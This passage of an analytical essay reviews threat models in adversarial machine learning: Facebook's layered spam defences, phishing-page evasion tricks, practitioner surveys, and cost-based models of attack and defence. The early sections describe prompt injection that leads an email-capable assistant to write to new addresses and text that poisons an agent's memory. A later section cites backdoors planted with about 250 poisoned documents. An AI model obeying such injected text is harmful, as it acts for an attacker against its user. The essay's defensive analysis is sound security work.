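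The result depends on where the designer draws the system's boundary. If the system is the model alone, the attack succeeds 30% of the time. If it is the whole product, and the product asks the user before writing to a new address, the attack also needs the user's approval. If users approve one such request in ten, the success rate falls to 3%. Cutting off the mailbox whenever the assistant reads outside pages lowers the rate to zero, although the model itself is no more resistant to the attack. The approval rate isn't constant, because an attacker who knows that the product asks the user will write a page that makes the request look reasonable. The simulation should allow the attacker to do this.

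Vassilev and colleagues give similar advice. They consider existing defences against prompt injection incomplete, and suggest that designers assume the model will sometimes produce malicious output. A designer can then use several models with different permissions, or let the model interact with untrusted sources only through narrow, well-defined interfaces.

Misuse may be less distinct from an integrity violation than NIST's separate category implies. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation in a generative system as forcing it to "misperform against its intended objectives" and to produce output that suits the attacker. A model meets that definition when a user persuades it to answer a request its owner intended it to refuse. The separate category is still useful because it helps designers remember that the ordinary user may be the attacker and an outsider the victim. But these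 differences in motive and victim fit within the attacker's goal and don't require a fourth component of the threat model.

Official bodies have mostly extended existing frameworks in the same way. In spring 2026 the United States and its allies issued guidance on AI agents that places their risks within established cybersecurity frameworks, according to National Law Review's *U.S. and Allies Release "Careful Adoption" Guidance for Agentic AI* (2026). In October 2026 MITRE also added AI techniques to its general catalogue, ATT&CK (MITRE ATT&CK, *Updates*, 2026). The additions include prompt injection and the use of AI agents to extract information, according to Mimura (2026) in *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開*, a Japanese article on the release. ATLAS has gained entries for agents too, such as harvesting the credentials of an agent's tools. Akamai explains that if an agent has standing access to a company's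 files and customer records, whoever controls the agent has that access as well.

Drawing the boundary is harder for an agent than for a spam filter, however. A filter's designer knows where messages come in, but an agent chooses which pages to open and which tools to call, so the set of people who can write part of its input changes as it works. When one company trains the model, another builds the product and a third supplies the tools, each may see only part of the boundary. The formula above also assumes that the attacker writes only r. If the agent keeps notes between tasks, text from a web page can reappear in a later task as part of what looks like the agent's own memory, so the designer has to count that memory among the things the attacker can change.

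The boundary does not help with open-ended harm. A designer can list forbidden actions for an assistant with a mailbox and test for each. A general chatbot that answers questions from the public produces only text, and somebody has to decide which texts are harmful and how harmful they are. The attacker's knowledge and capability are easy to state for such a chatbot, but nobody has managed to write down the attacker's objective, A. Schwinn and colleagues therefore ask for narrower objectives that different laboratories can measure in the same way.

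## How well research threat models match real systems and attackers

In most published experiments, the simulated attacker faces a single model and sees its scores or answers. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that real attackers are rarely in this position and mostly use simpler methods than the ones researchers study. Four of the six authors worked for Meta, Norton or the AI security company Robust Intelligence, and a fifth, Fabio Pierazzi, had turned feature-space attacks into working Android malware.

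### Models and the systems around them

A machine-learning model turns an input into an output, such as a score. A machine-learning system is the whole product, which prepares the input, may run several models alongside fixed rules, and determines what to do with the results. Some inputs never reach a model. For example, a network intrusion detector may handle traffic that matches a known attack signature without using machine learning.

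Apruzzese and colleagues classify systems by what their users can see and control:

- **Open** systems have public source code. Examples are OpenPilot, a driver-assistance program, and GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI.
- **Closed** systems keep their code and components hidden, but users can submit inputs and see outputs. Google Translate is free to use, while other services charge a fee or limit the number of queries.
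- **Invisible** systems act on people who can neither configure them nor see what they output. An employee may never learn that an intrusion detector raised an alarm about his computer. If an administrator blocks the computer days later, he may not know why.

An invisible system can still be open or closed to the administrators who run it. Its invisibility to attackers matters for the query attacks and surrogate models that researchers study. An attacker who wants to use the target's outputs to label training data for her surrogate has to see those outputs, and an invisible system gives her only late and ambiguous hints.

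### Facebook's four layers

The first case study describes how Facebook handles spam, such as a pornographic picture posted with a link. Research papers usually model this as one classifier that examines the post and immediately tells the author whether it may appear. Facebook has four layers of defence, and the spammer has to get past all of them:

1. The automation layer looks for scripts and bots, which also stops attackers from sending many queries in a short time.
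2. The access layer checks whether whoever is posting obtained the right to do so legitimately, since most abuse comes from fake or hijacked accounts.
3. The activity layer looks for behaviour that differs from that of ordinary users, such as acting unusually fast.
4. The application layer examines the content, for instance with a neural network that detects nudity.

Only the fourth layer resembles the classifier in most papers. A spammer usually can't tell which layer blocked him. The layers also share information, so an account that looks slightly fake may get a lower posting limit. A separate component then sets the response, which may be a ban, a CAPTCHA or waiting, and the same post can get different responses at different times.

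Suppose, for illustration, that each of the first three layers independently lets through 30% of a spammer's attempts, and the content classifier lets through 20%. Then 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.54%, of his attempts succeed. If he learns to fool the classifier every time, the share rises to 2.7%. That is a fivefold increase, the same as if the classifier were the only defense, but the other layers still block more than 97% of his attempts.

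A reviewer of the paper objected that a spammer who uploads a picture behaves much like millions of other users. Apruzzese and colleagues replied that a single spam post earns very little, so professional spammers have to post in bulk, which gives them away. The activity layer will miss a patient spammer who imitates ordinary users, but they accept this because such attacks cost too much to be common. This argument depends on the low value of each post, so it wouldn't apply to a fraudster who needs only one message to reach one wealthy victim. The case study also contains no figures on how much abuse each layer stops, so it provides evidence of how Facebook built its defences but little evidence of how well they work.

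### Phishing pages that confused a detector

To find out whether attackers use adversarial examples, Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. In August 2022 it held more than 1,600 reports. The keyword "evasion" returned two of them and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

They then looked at a security company that detects phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to steal passwords. Its detector uses several image classifiers to compare logos, find login forms and judge how closely a page resembles a known site. When the combined result is uncertain, the system sends the page to a human analyst.

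In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers looked through 4,600 of these before they had found 100 that might be deliberate attempts at evasion. Most of the others had been marked as uncertain because they looked unlike anything in the detector's training data, for example because a company had changed its logo.

| Trick | Pages, out of 100 |
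|---|---|
| Altering the company name in the logo | 25 |
| Blurring the logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| Leaving out the company name | 16 |
| Leaving out the logo | 13 |
| Using a different logo | 12 |
| Stretching the logo | 11 |
| Adding duplicate forms or images | 10 |
| Adding background patterns | 8 |
| Disguising words such as "log in" | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

Some pages combined several tricks. Many of the tricks prevent software from reading the text in an image, as image spammers did in 2006. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that attackers use low-effort methods that are unlikely to involve gradients.

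"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" acknowledges that it can't prove the claim in its title. A blurred logo looks the same whether the attacker guessed that blurring would help or computed it, and only the attacker could say for certain which happened. The paper expresses hope that forensic methods will eventually settle such questions, and it ends by allowing that real attackers may compute gradients.

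The conclusion is also limited because the researchers saw only pages the detector was uncertain about. An attacker who runs a maximum-confidence attack tries to make the detector label a page harmless with high confidence, and if this works, no analyst sees the page. The study is therefore good evidence that simple tricks cause trouble for a commercial detector, but weaker evidence that nobody uses more elaborate ones.

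### What query counts leave out

Researchers often measure the effort behind an attack by the number of queries it needs. Apruzzese and colleagues tested this measure on data from a 2021 contest. Each team had to edit the HTML of ten phishing pages so that the pages looked the same to a visitor but got a phishing probability below 0.1 from seven detectors. The teams saw these probabilities but not the detectors' code. Four teams succeeded with every page on every detector, and the contest ranked them by the number of queries they used.

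| Rank | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| 2 | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| 3 | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 |

Submitting all ten pages to all seven detectors takes 70 queries, so even the winners' queries amounted to fewer than five full attempts. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, relied on detailed knowledge of HTML. The third-placed team was one person who finished in 12 days. Apruzzese and colleagues estimate that the winners spent eight times as much time, although two people working for 42 days is seven times as much as one person working for 12. Even seven times is an upper limit, because nobody recorded what the winners did before day 31.

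The winners said they had considered using queries to copy the detectors, but gave up the idea when they saw on the public leaderboard that another team had needed only 343 queries. The fourth team's thousands of queries were automated and probably required little human work. Query counts are therefore a poor guide to which attack was easiest to carry out. Because the contest rewarded using few queries, it doesn't show which method a criminal would choose, but a criminal with no query limit would have little reason to imitate the winners.

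A 2020 malware contest shows how far anticipating the attacker can help. In its first phase, teams submitted detectors that had to catch at least 90% of malware with at most 1% false alarms. The winning detector, by Quiring and co-workers, combined a machine-learning model with known malware signatures and a component to catch attackers probing it with queries. It stopped 77% of the malware submitted in the second phase. Yet Ceschin and co-workers got all 50 of their malware samples past every detector by embedding each in another program, a well-known trick that needs no gradients.

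### What researchers tested from 2019 to 2021

Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed the 88 papers on attacks and defences that appeared at the four leading computer security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 89% tested only neural networks and 63% used images, while only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection. About a fifth tested a deployed system, and none of those systems was invisible.

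The paper's introduction also says that 80% of the studies ran their experiments on "benchmarks", meaning standard public data sets. According to the appendix, this figure covers all studies that attacked models the researchers had built themselves, including some models built with private data. The figure is therefore better evidence that researchers rarely test real products than that they rely on public data.

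The review leaves out machine-learning conferences, so it doesn't describe the whole field. Within the four conferences it covers, research was already becoming more varied, with the share of papers that used images falling from over 75% in 2019 to about 50% in 2021. Apruzzese and colleagues stress that each paper was legitimate on its own, and that the gaps appear only when the papers are considered together.

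They praise two attacks from the review because neither needed to fool the model. In the first, Xiao and co-workers made large pictures that turned into different pictures when a system shrank them to the size its model required. The model correctly labelled the shrunken picture, but a person would have seen only the original. In the second, Nassi and co-workers showed self-driving cars flat "phantom" images of people, and the cars stopped, as their designers intended them to do for anything shaped like a person.

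These attacks limit what a white-box test of a model can prove. A sound test gives an upper bound on the damage from attacks on that model. That bound may overstate the danger to a product like Facebook's, where other layers catch much of what the model misses. It may also understate the danger, because an attacker can succeed through a part of the product that the test left out.

The gap between research and deployed products has persisted in newer areas. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) reviews work on agents that search the web repeatedly and write a report from what they find. Of the studies it reviews, 55.9% used simulated or offline documents, 32.4% used the real web, and none tested a poisoning attack on a commercial product from beginning to end. Of the 14 studies that tested defences, almost none used an attack adapted to the defence. Moving experiments to the real web would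 fix only part of the problem, because a weak attack can make a defence look effective there too.

### A threat model for the whole system

Apruzzese and colleagues want every threat model to specify how the attacker relates to each component of the system. They keep the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability from Biggio and Roli's framework, and add strategy, the method of attack. In Biggio and Roli's framework, the strategy is the solution to an optimisation problem defined by the other three.

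| Part | For the model alone | For the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get the page classified as harmless | Get a person to enter a password on the page |
| Knowledge | Training data, features, algorithm and parameters | Also how the system captures pages, which rules it applies and when it asks an analyst |
| Capability | Change pixels and see a score | Edit the page, then wait to see whether it appears on the company's blocklist |
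| Strategy | Follow the gradient | Blur the logo, or attack something other than the model |

The attacker in the right-hand column has to fool a person as well as the software, so he can't distort the page beyond recognition. He also gets much less feedback. To find out whether the detector flagged the page, he would have to subscribe to the company's product and wait for the page to appear on the blocklist.

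The difference can also be written as a formula. Let p be the preprocessing, f the model and r the rule that turns the model's output into a decision. An attack on the model looks for an input x′ that changes f(x′), while an attack on the system looks for a real object z, such as a web page, that changes

r(f(p(z))).

In the image-shrinking attack, the model f classified the shrunken image p(z) correctly, but p(z) no longer showed the same thing as the original image z. An attacker who knows f perfectly but knows nothing about the preprocessing step p therefore has only limited knowledge of the system, although many papers would call her a white-box attacker.

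Like Suciu and co-workers, Apruzzese and colleagues found that papers use these labels inconsistently, so an attacker called "white-box" in one paper may be called "gray-box" in another. They recommend replacing the labels with a statement of whether the attacker has perfect, limited or zero knowledge of each component. Similarly, a paper that gives the attacker "access" to a component should specify whether she can read it, change it or only send it inputs.

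Apruzzese and colleagues want to reserve the word "evasion" for the goal of getting past a detector, whatever the method. Biggio and Roli use it for attacks that change inputs at test time. An intruder who plants a backdoor to get past a lock has carried out a poisoning attack in Biggio and Roli's terms, but Apruzzese and colleagues would call it evasion. Security staff already use the word as Apruzzese and colleagues do, so researchers should state which sense they mean.

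This position depends on help from companies, because outside researchers can't describe components they have never seen. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest that companies publish outlines of their systems, as Meta did for the case study, and pay outsiders who report weaknesses. They also ask researchers to release their code and to treat errors in it as lessons rather than grounds for blame. Only 51% of the 88 papers had public code. A further position, that threat models should include the costs of attack and defence, changes the proactive cycle.

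### What outsiders can reach

The case studies describe a few large systems. To see how common research papers' assumptions are elsewhere, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. They recruited respondents between April and July 2023 through social media, online communities and personal contacts. Just over half of the respondents had models in production.

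The researchers took six well-studied attacks: poisoning, backdoors, evasion, model stealing, and two privacy attacks that infer facts about the training data. For each, they listed what the attacker must be able to see or change. They then asked every participant to choose one project and say whether outsiders could reach its training data, parameters, inputs and outputs. An attack was possible in principle if outsiders could reach everything it required.

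The most common arrangement (32.8% of participants) let outsiders send inputs and see outputs but kept the training data and parameters private. Another 25.1% allowed no outside access, and 7.4% accepted inputs without returning outputs. A white-box evasion attack was possible for only 4.1% of participants, and a black-box one for 34.6%.

Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries that published attacks needed with the number that participants allowed over a model's lifetime.

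| Queries | Black-box evasion papers | Model-stealing papers | Participants who allow this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 5 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 9 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 16 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 0 | 10 | 1.1% |
| No limit | – | – | 15.6% |

The remaining 19.1% didn't answer. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers concentrate on moderate numbers of queries, while companies tend to allow either very few or an unlimited number. This mismatch matters less than it seems from the table, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works where there is no limit. About 24% of the participants allow 1,000 queries (the sum of the last three rows). An attack that needs fewer than 100 could work against between 28.8% and 44.4%, depending on how many it needs. Reducing the queries an attack needs from 1,000 to a few dozen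 would therefore make more systems vulnerable, but many already are.

For poisoning, 71.6% of participants said that outsiders couldn't access their training data, and 6.6% said that anyone could. But of the participants whose final training data was inaccessible, 10% had taken more than three quarters of it from public sources such as the internet, where an attacker could tamper with it before it was collected. About 48% of all participants fine-tuned models made by others, which could already contain a backdoor.

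Grosse and colleagues used the share of participants' training data that was public to estimate how much an attacker could alter. In 13 of 16 poisoning papers, the attacker changed 10% to 30% of the training data, but fewer than 10.7% of participants had a public share in that range. They call such threat models too generous to the attacker. The criticism applies to attacks that need a large share of the data, but not to the backdoors of Souly and colleagues, which needed about 250 poisoned documents regardless of the training set's size. A company that takes 1% of a large collection from the internet could still collect that many poisoned documents.

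All these figures depend on what participants knew and chose to report, and Grosse and colleagues warn that real exposure may be higher. They put the margin of error at about 6%, but that calculation assumes a random sample, and their participants were people who responded to an invitation. Most participants also worked for companies in Europe and North America. The survey is stronger evidence for the broad conclusion that full access to a model is rare and query access is common than for any exact percentage.

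They advise studying attackers with less access, without abandoning the defences. All six attacks were possible for at least some participants, and a company whose system matches a rare threat model still has to defend it.

### Red teams and practitioners

Like the Facebook case study, Microsoft's red team has looked at whole products, in this case generative AI products, as well as the models inside them. Its 2025 report, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* by Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, lists eight lessons. The first is to understand what a system can do and where people use it, and the second is that "you don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system". According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, the report covers 80 operations since 2021. Apps and features made up 45% of the products, models 24%, plugins 16%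 and copilots 15%. Microsoft says the report's five case studies include traditional security flaws as well as harms specific to AI.

This evidence supports the first half of Apruzzese and colleagues' argument, since people who set out to break these products could do it without gradients. It is weaker support for the second half, because a red team imitates attackers and chooses its own methods. The same caution applies to MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, which includes exercises alongside real incidents.

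Practitioners have long given these attacks a low priority. In interviews with 28 organisations in 2020, another Microsoft group found that most didn't know how to respond to an attack on machine learning, and Apruzzese and colleagues saw little change in later studies up to 2022. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent survey, in which professionals with a background in security were more likely to worry about such attacks, while a background in machine learning made no significant difference. The survey covered only 12 people, some recruited at a conference in 2023. The two tests for work or education in machine learning gave p = 0.056 and p = 0.101. The first is so close to the usual threshold of 0.05 that a single different answer might have changed the conclusion.

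Greater awareness of AI security may not change how companies set up their systems. In the larger survey by Grosse and colleagues, participants who knew more about AI security gave outsiders about as much access as those who knew less. The researchers suspect that access depends more on the business model and the application. A translation service, for example, has to accept text from strangers however much its designers know about attacks.

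Low priority can also reflect the quality of the available defences. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that better engineering can't make up for a lack of openly tested defences. This is its reply to the objection, which it takes seriously, that the field has enough defences on paper and companies don't use them because they slow products down, reduce accuracy or require new infrastructure.

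### What past attacks can show

In July 2022, Battista Biggio talked on Twitter with two members of the AI team at Sophos, which sells antivirus software, about the value of this research. Joshua Saxe explained why resistance to adversarial examples wasn't the team's first priority, and posted a picture comparing the simple detector that researchers imagine with the many components of a real one. Biggio largely agreed, but thought that a computer search over realistic changes to a file could still find blind spots in a complex system.

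Konstantin Berlin, who led the Sophos team, asked why the company should prioritize adversarial attacks when plenty of more common attacks already got past detectors. He predicted that Sophos would block most of the published attacks within hours if someone used them on a large scale. Biggio answered that he and his colleagues had wanted to show that neural networks that read a file's raw bytes are much less secure than people assumed. They had never tried to defeat a complete antivirus product.

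Apruzzese and colleagues think the two sides had different attackers in mind. Sophos worries about criminals who attack many customers at once and so leave a pattern that analysts can recognise. In many research papers, the attacker acts rarely and tries not to be noticed. Berlin's prediction, even if correct, doesn't apply to that second kind of attacker.

The small number of recorded incidents also doesn't show that such attackers are rare. An attack is recorded only if the victim notices it, recognises that it exploited a model, and reports it. Apruzzese and colleagues' 2022 search could also find only reports that contained their keywords, and a journalist describing how spam got past a filter might never write "evasion". *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites earlier work for the claim that attacks on machine-learning systems are significantly more frequent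 than many practitioners realise. Grosse and colleagues offer a less worrying explanation for the low count, that few companies give outsiders enough access for the attacks that researchers study. Both explanations may be true, and a count of known incidents can't show how much each contributes.

Biggio and Roli designed the proactive cycle for attacks that haven't happened yet, so a record of past attacks can't refute it. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that powerful attackers may one day target the models inside real systems. Attackers' current methods also depend on the defences they face. Phishers crop logos because cropping works. If detectors could handle cropped logos, phishers would have a reason to try something harder, as image spammers did.

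The tricks in the phishing study were not new. Researchers had described ways of hiding text from OCR software more than a decade earlier, including in a survey that Biggio and Roli helped to write. A designer who limits the simulated attacker to tiny changes in pixel values will miss these tricks, however powerful the search. As Biggio suggested to Sophos, the designer can instead have a computer search combinations of changes that attackers actually make, such as cropping, blurring and misspelling. That search covers the attacks already in use and may find a combination that nobody has tried.

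## Adding costs to the threat model

In the last step of the proactive cycle, the designer develops a countermeasure if the simulated attack does enough damage, but Biggio and Roli don't specify how much is enough. A security evaluation curve can show that a spammer who changes 50 words gets every message past a filter, but not whether any spammer would make that effort or whether a stronger filter would cost its owner more than the spam does.

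In their 2014 framework paper, Biggio and colleagues in the Cagliari group wanted designs that force attackers to use more time, skill and resources. But they gave the designer no way to record how much an attacker uses or what the attack gains him. Two earlier papers on spam filters had put the attacker's costs into formulas.

### A game with costs on both sides

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described spam filtering as a game between two players, Classifier and Adversary. Classifier pays a cost Vᵢ to measure feature i and receives a utility U_C from each decision, positive if the decision is right and negative if it is wrong. Adversary pays Wᵢ to change feature i, gains when a malicious message gets through, and loses when Classifier catches it.

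The classifier's utilities determine how suspicious a message must be before the filter blocks it. Suppose a correct decision has a utility of 1, a missed spam message −1 and a blocked legitimate message −10. Blocking then has the higher expected utility only if the message is more than (1 + 10) / (1 + 1) = 5.5 times as likely to be spam as to be legitimate.

Adversary looks for the cheapest set of changes that gets a message through, and makes them only if they cost less than the difference between success and failure is worth to him. In the toy spam filter, "cheap pills" scores 4, and the score has to fall below zero. Suppose that each change makes the message a little worse at selling pills:

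| Change | Lowers the score by | Costs the spammer |
|---|---|---|
| Disguise "pills" | 3 | 3 cents |
| Disguise "cheap" | 2 | 1 cent |
| Add "meeting" | 2 | 0.5 cents |
| Add "attached" | 1.5 | 0.5 cents |

Two changes are enough if one of them is disguising "pills", but the cheapest such pair costs 3.5 cents. Making the other three changes costs only 2 cents and lowers the score to −1.5. If getting through is worth 3 cents, the spammer makes those three changes. A designer who measured attack strength by the number of changed words would have simulated the pair, which this spammer would never use. If getting through is worth only 1.5 cents, he sends the message unchanged and the filter blocks it, even though he could have evaded the filter.

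A real filter has thousands of words, and finding the lowest-cost combination is as hard as the knapsack problem, which has no known fast exact solution. Dalvi and colleagues rounded the scores to whole steps and built up the answer one feature at a time, which gives a close approximation in reasonable time.

Dalvi and colleagues have the players take turns. Classifier starts with an ordinary filter, Adversary finds his best response, and Classifier then builds a filter for the altered messages. They didn't try to find an equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by changing strategy alone, because computing one is generally intractable. In their spam experiments, a filter built this way could greatly outperform an ordinary one. The method assumes that each player knows all of the other's costs and utilities, which they call unlikely in practice, but they think each side could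 make a rough guess.

### The cheapest message that gets through

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that attackers rarely know the classifier perfectly and have to learn about it by experiment. Their attacker can submit any message and see whether the filter blocks it. He starts with one message that the filter blocks, one that it passes, and an ideal message xᵃ, the best sales pitch he can write. The cost of sending a different message x is

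a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|,

where aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. Removing the product's name would have a high aᵢ, and removing a filler word a low one. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest a(x) of any message that the filter passes. It measures security in the attacker's terms, as the least he must give up to evade the filter.

For a linear classifier whose features can take any value, the attacker's best strategy is to change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. Lowd and Meek proved that he can get as close as he likes to the minimum cost with a number of queries that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. For features that are either present or absent, like words, they proved that he can get within twice the minimum cost if every change costs the same. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* extends the approach to a wider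 family of classifiers and shows that the attacker doesn't need to reconstruct the boundary between the classes.

In these results, a(x) is the cost of the message itself. It doesn't include the queries or working hours the spammer spends finding that message, so a spammer who needs 5,000 queries can end up with the same a(x) as one who needs 50.

### Likelihood, risk and the price of a defence

Apruzzese and colleagues want every threat model to include costs for both the attacker and the defender. They present this as an extension of Biggio and Roli's cycle, because even a damaging attack may be so unattractive that nobody will launch it. The extended cycle therefore asks the designer to make three comparisons:

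| Question | What the designer compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Will anyone attack? | The attacker's benefit and cost | Likelihood |
| How much does it matter? | Likelihood and damage | Risk |
| Is a defence worthwhile? | Risk and the cost of the defence | Build it, leave it, or look closer |

An attack is very likely if it brings a high benefit at low cost, and unlikely only if it brings a low benefit at high cost. The designer should build a cheap defence against a high risk and skip an expensive defence against a low one. An expensive defence against a high risk and a cheap defence against a low risk are both rated "maybe", so the designer needs actual numbers to decide.

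The attacker's costs include equipment, queries, working time, expertise and the consequences of getting caught. The defender's costs include building, running, periodically testing and maintaining the countermeasure, as well as any loss of accuracy. Of the 88 research papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, 27% didn't mention cost. Another 57% measured some cost, but often left out human effort. As an imperfect remedy, Apruzzese and colleagues suggest estimating how long it took to write the code for an attack or defence, for example from the code's dated history of changes.

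A query count can leave out most of an attack's cost. At invented prices of one cent a query and $300 for a day's work, the winners of the 2021 phishing contest would have spent $3.20 on queries and up to $25,200 on labour. The person in third place would have spent $6.08 on queries and $3,600 on labour.

In answer to a reviewer, Apruzzese and colleagues also advise designers to assume the attacker is an expert in the general field, such as web programming. This advice is hard to reconcile with counting expertise as a cost unless the designer separates the attacker's abilities from what he pays for them. The threat model can assume he has the skill and still include the price of hiring someone who has it.

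They also warn against treating the attacker's gain as the defender's loss. In their example, a criminal gets ransomware past a detector and demands a ransom from the customer who bought the detector. If the customer pays, the criminal gains the ransom and the customer loses it, but the detector's maker usually loses little because its contract or insurance protects it. If the customer refuses, the criminal gains nothing, but the customer still has damaged computers, and the detector's maker may even earn money by helping to repair them. So the company that decides whether to improve the detector often isn't the one harmed when it fails.

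### When a better attack pays

An invented example shows how costs determine which attack a spammer chooses. A crafted attack costs $2,000 to prepare and gets 90% of messages through. A crude one costs $50 and gets 5% through. Each delivered message earns $0.10. If the spammer sends n messages, his profits are

crafted: 0.09n − 2,000

crude: 0.005n − 50.

The crafted attack is more profitable when 0.085n exceeds 1,950, which happens above about 22,900 messages.

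| Messages sent | Profit from the crafted attack | Profit from the crude attack |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | −$1,550 | −$25 |
| 15,000 | −$650 | $25 |
| 100,000 | $7,000 | $450 |
| 1,000,000 | $88,000 | $4,950 |

Below 10,000 messages, neither attack makes money. Between 10,000 and about 22,900, a rational spammer uses the crude attack even if he knows how to build the crafted one. Anyone who studied only his messages might wrongly conclude that he lacked the skill.

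The defender can influence n as well as the success rates. If analysts recognise the crafted messages and block them after 20,000, the attack loses $200, even though the filter is no harder to fool. This economic reasoning underlies the Sophos team's confidence that it could block most published attacks within hours.

### Whether a robust model is worth its price

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, apply similar reasoning to the defender. A robust model, in their sense, is one that an adversary can't easily subvert. They argue that most real-world applications may not immediately need one, because robust models cost more to train and make more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

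Their formula compares an ordinary model with a robust one, using these quantities:

- A is the ordinary model's accuracy.
- z is the accuracy lost by making the model robust.
- p is the share of all predictions that are attacks.
- c_n is the cost of an ordinary error, and c_a the cost of a successful attack.

The expected cost per prediction is then

ordinary model: c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a p

robust model: c_n(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + c_a p(1 − A + z).

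In each line, the first term covers ordinary errors and the second covers attacks. Every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. Raff and colleagues write that they assume no attack on the robust model succeeds, but in the formula, attacks on that model succeed as often as it makes ordinary errors.

Setting the two costs equal gives the largest loss of accuracy that a company should accept:

z = c_a p A / (c_n(1 − p) + c_a p).

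If both kinds of error cost the same, this reduces to z = Ap. With an accuracy of 95% and attacks making up 1% of predictions, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate. (Two of the equations printed in the paper contain slips, but this result is correct.)

Equal costs are a poor assumption for many companies, as the paper points out with the example of a bank. After an ordinary mistaken loan, the bank may recover the money voluntarily or through the courts, whereas a criminal may have moved it abroad. The acceptable loss of accuracy rises quickly with the cost of an attack:

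| Cost of an attack, relative to an ordinary error | Largest acceptable loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same | 0.95 percentage points |
| 10 times | 8.7 points |
| 100 times | 47.7 points |

The recommendation against robust models therefore depends heavily on a ratio that each company has to estimate for itself.

Extra training costs count against robustness. If D_R is the additional cost per prediction and both kinds of error cost the same, a robust model pays only when an error costs more than

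D_R / (Ap − z).

Suppose robustness adds $50,000 to the cost of a model that makes a million predictions, or $0.05 each, and lowers accuracy by half a point. With the earlier values of A and p, the robust model saves money only if an error costs more than 0.05 / 0.0045, or about $11. If the accuracy loss z is larger than Ap, the robust model never saves money, however much errors cost.

Raff and colleagues estimate that robust training can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. The multiple depends on the method. Adversarial training that runs a ten-step attack on every example needs roughly 11 gradient calculations for each one in ordinary training. A designer may also need a larger model or more data.

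### Nine verdicts

The same paper sorts attacks into a grid by type and by the attacker's knowledge.

| | Black-box | Gray-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| Model inversion and stealing | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |

"Unrealistic" attacks are unlikely unless the defender is negligent. "Solvable" attacks have good remedies that don't require a robust model, such as differential privacy. "Impractical" attacks require information that costs the attacker too much to obtain. Raff and colleagues consider a robust model an important defence only against "realistic" attacks. They stress that these labels apply to an average company and reflect their own judgement of values such as "low" and "large".

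Their main argument against the white-box column is that an attacker with so much access usually has an easier option. Someone who can secretly alter a hospital's scans to fool a cancer detector could change the patient's record instead. A robust model is then a second line of defence after a break-in.

But some companies expose this information. The antivirus product Cylance combined a learned detector with a list of features of trusted files. Because people could install the product at home, outsiders could work out the list and add text from it to malware so that the detector accepted it as safe. Raff and colleagues consider robust methods one of the only workable remedies in that case. Companies that build on openly released models are also exposed, since attackers can download the same models.

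The verdict on poisoning has the weakest support of the nine. The formula was designed for evasion, where p measures how many of the model's inputs are attacks, but a poisoner may attack once, during training, and affect any number of later predictions. The paper also suggests that an attacker who has to change a lot of data would do better to put the effort into something else. That reasoning doesn't apply to Souly and colleagues' backdoors, which needed only about 250 documents.

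For many attacks, Raff and colleagues recommend changing the product around the model. A company can require a credit card before anyone may submit inputs, which raises the cost of every attack. It can also cryptographically sign each training example with its label to make later tampering detectable, although this doesn't help if the example was poisoned before it arrived. In one case, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a Chinese tax office's face check and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues suggest registering people in person and giving them cryptographic keys, which would remove the need to rely on the face-recognition model.

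### A robust model that costs more than it saves

Suppose a payment company suffers ten attacks a year, each costing $5,000 if it succeeds. Every attack succeeds against the present model, and a robust model would stop 60% of them, preventing 10 × 0.6 × $5,000 = $30,000 of losses a year. But the robust model would also make extra mistakes on 1% of the company's million yearly decisions. Each mistake costs $4, which adds $40,000 a year. The company would lose $10,000 a year by switching, before paying for training.

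The result could easily change. The robust model would be worth using if there were fourteen attacks a year, or if it lost less than 0.75% accuracy. It would also be worth using under Raff and colleagues' own assumptions. If it were 94% accurate and stopped 94% of attacks, as their formula implies, it would prevent $47,000 of losses. Their formula therefore favours robust models more than their conclusion might suggest.

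A designer can also look for a cheaper way to use the defence. If all ten attacks involve large transfers, and these make up a fifth of the decisions, the company could use the robust model only for large transfers. The added errors would then cost $8,000, and the model would still prevent $30,000 of losses, as long as the attackers didn't switch to small transfers.

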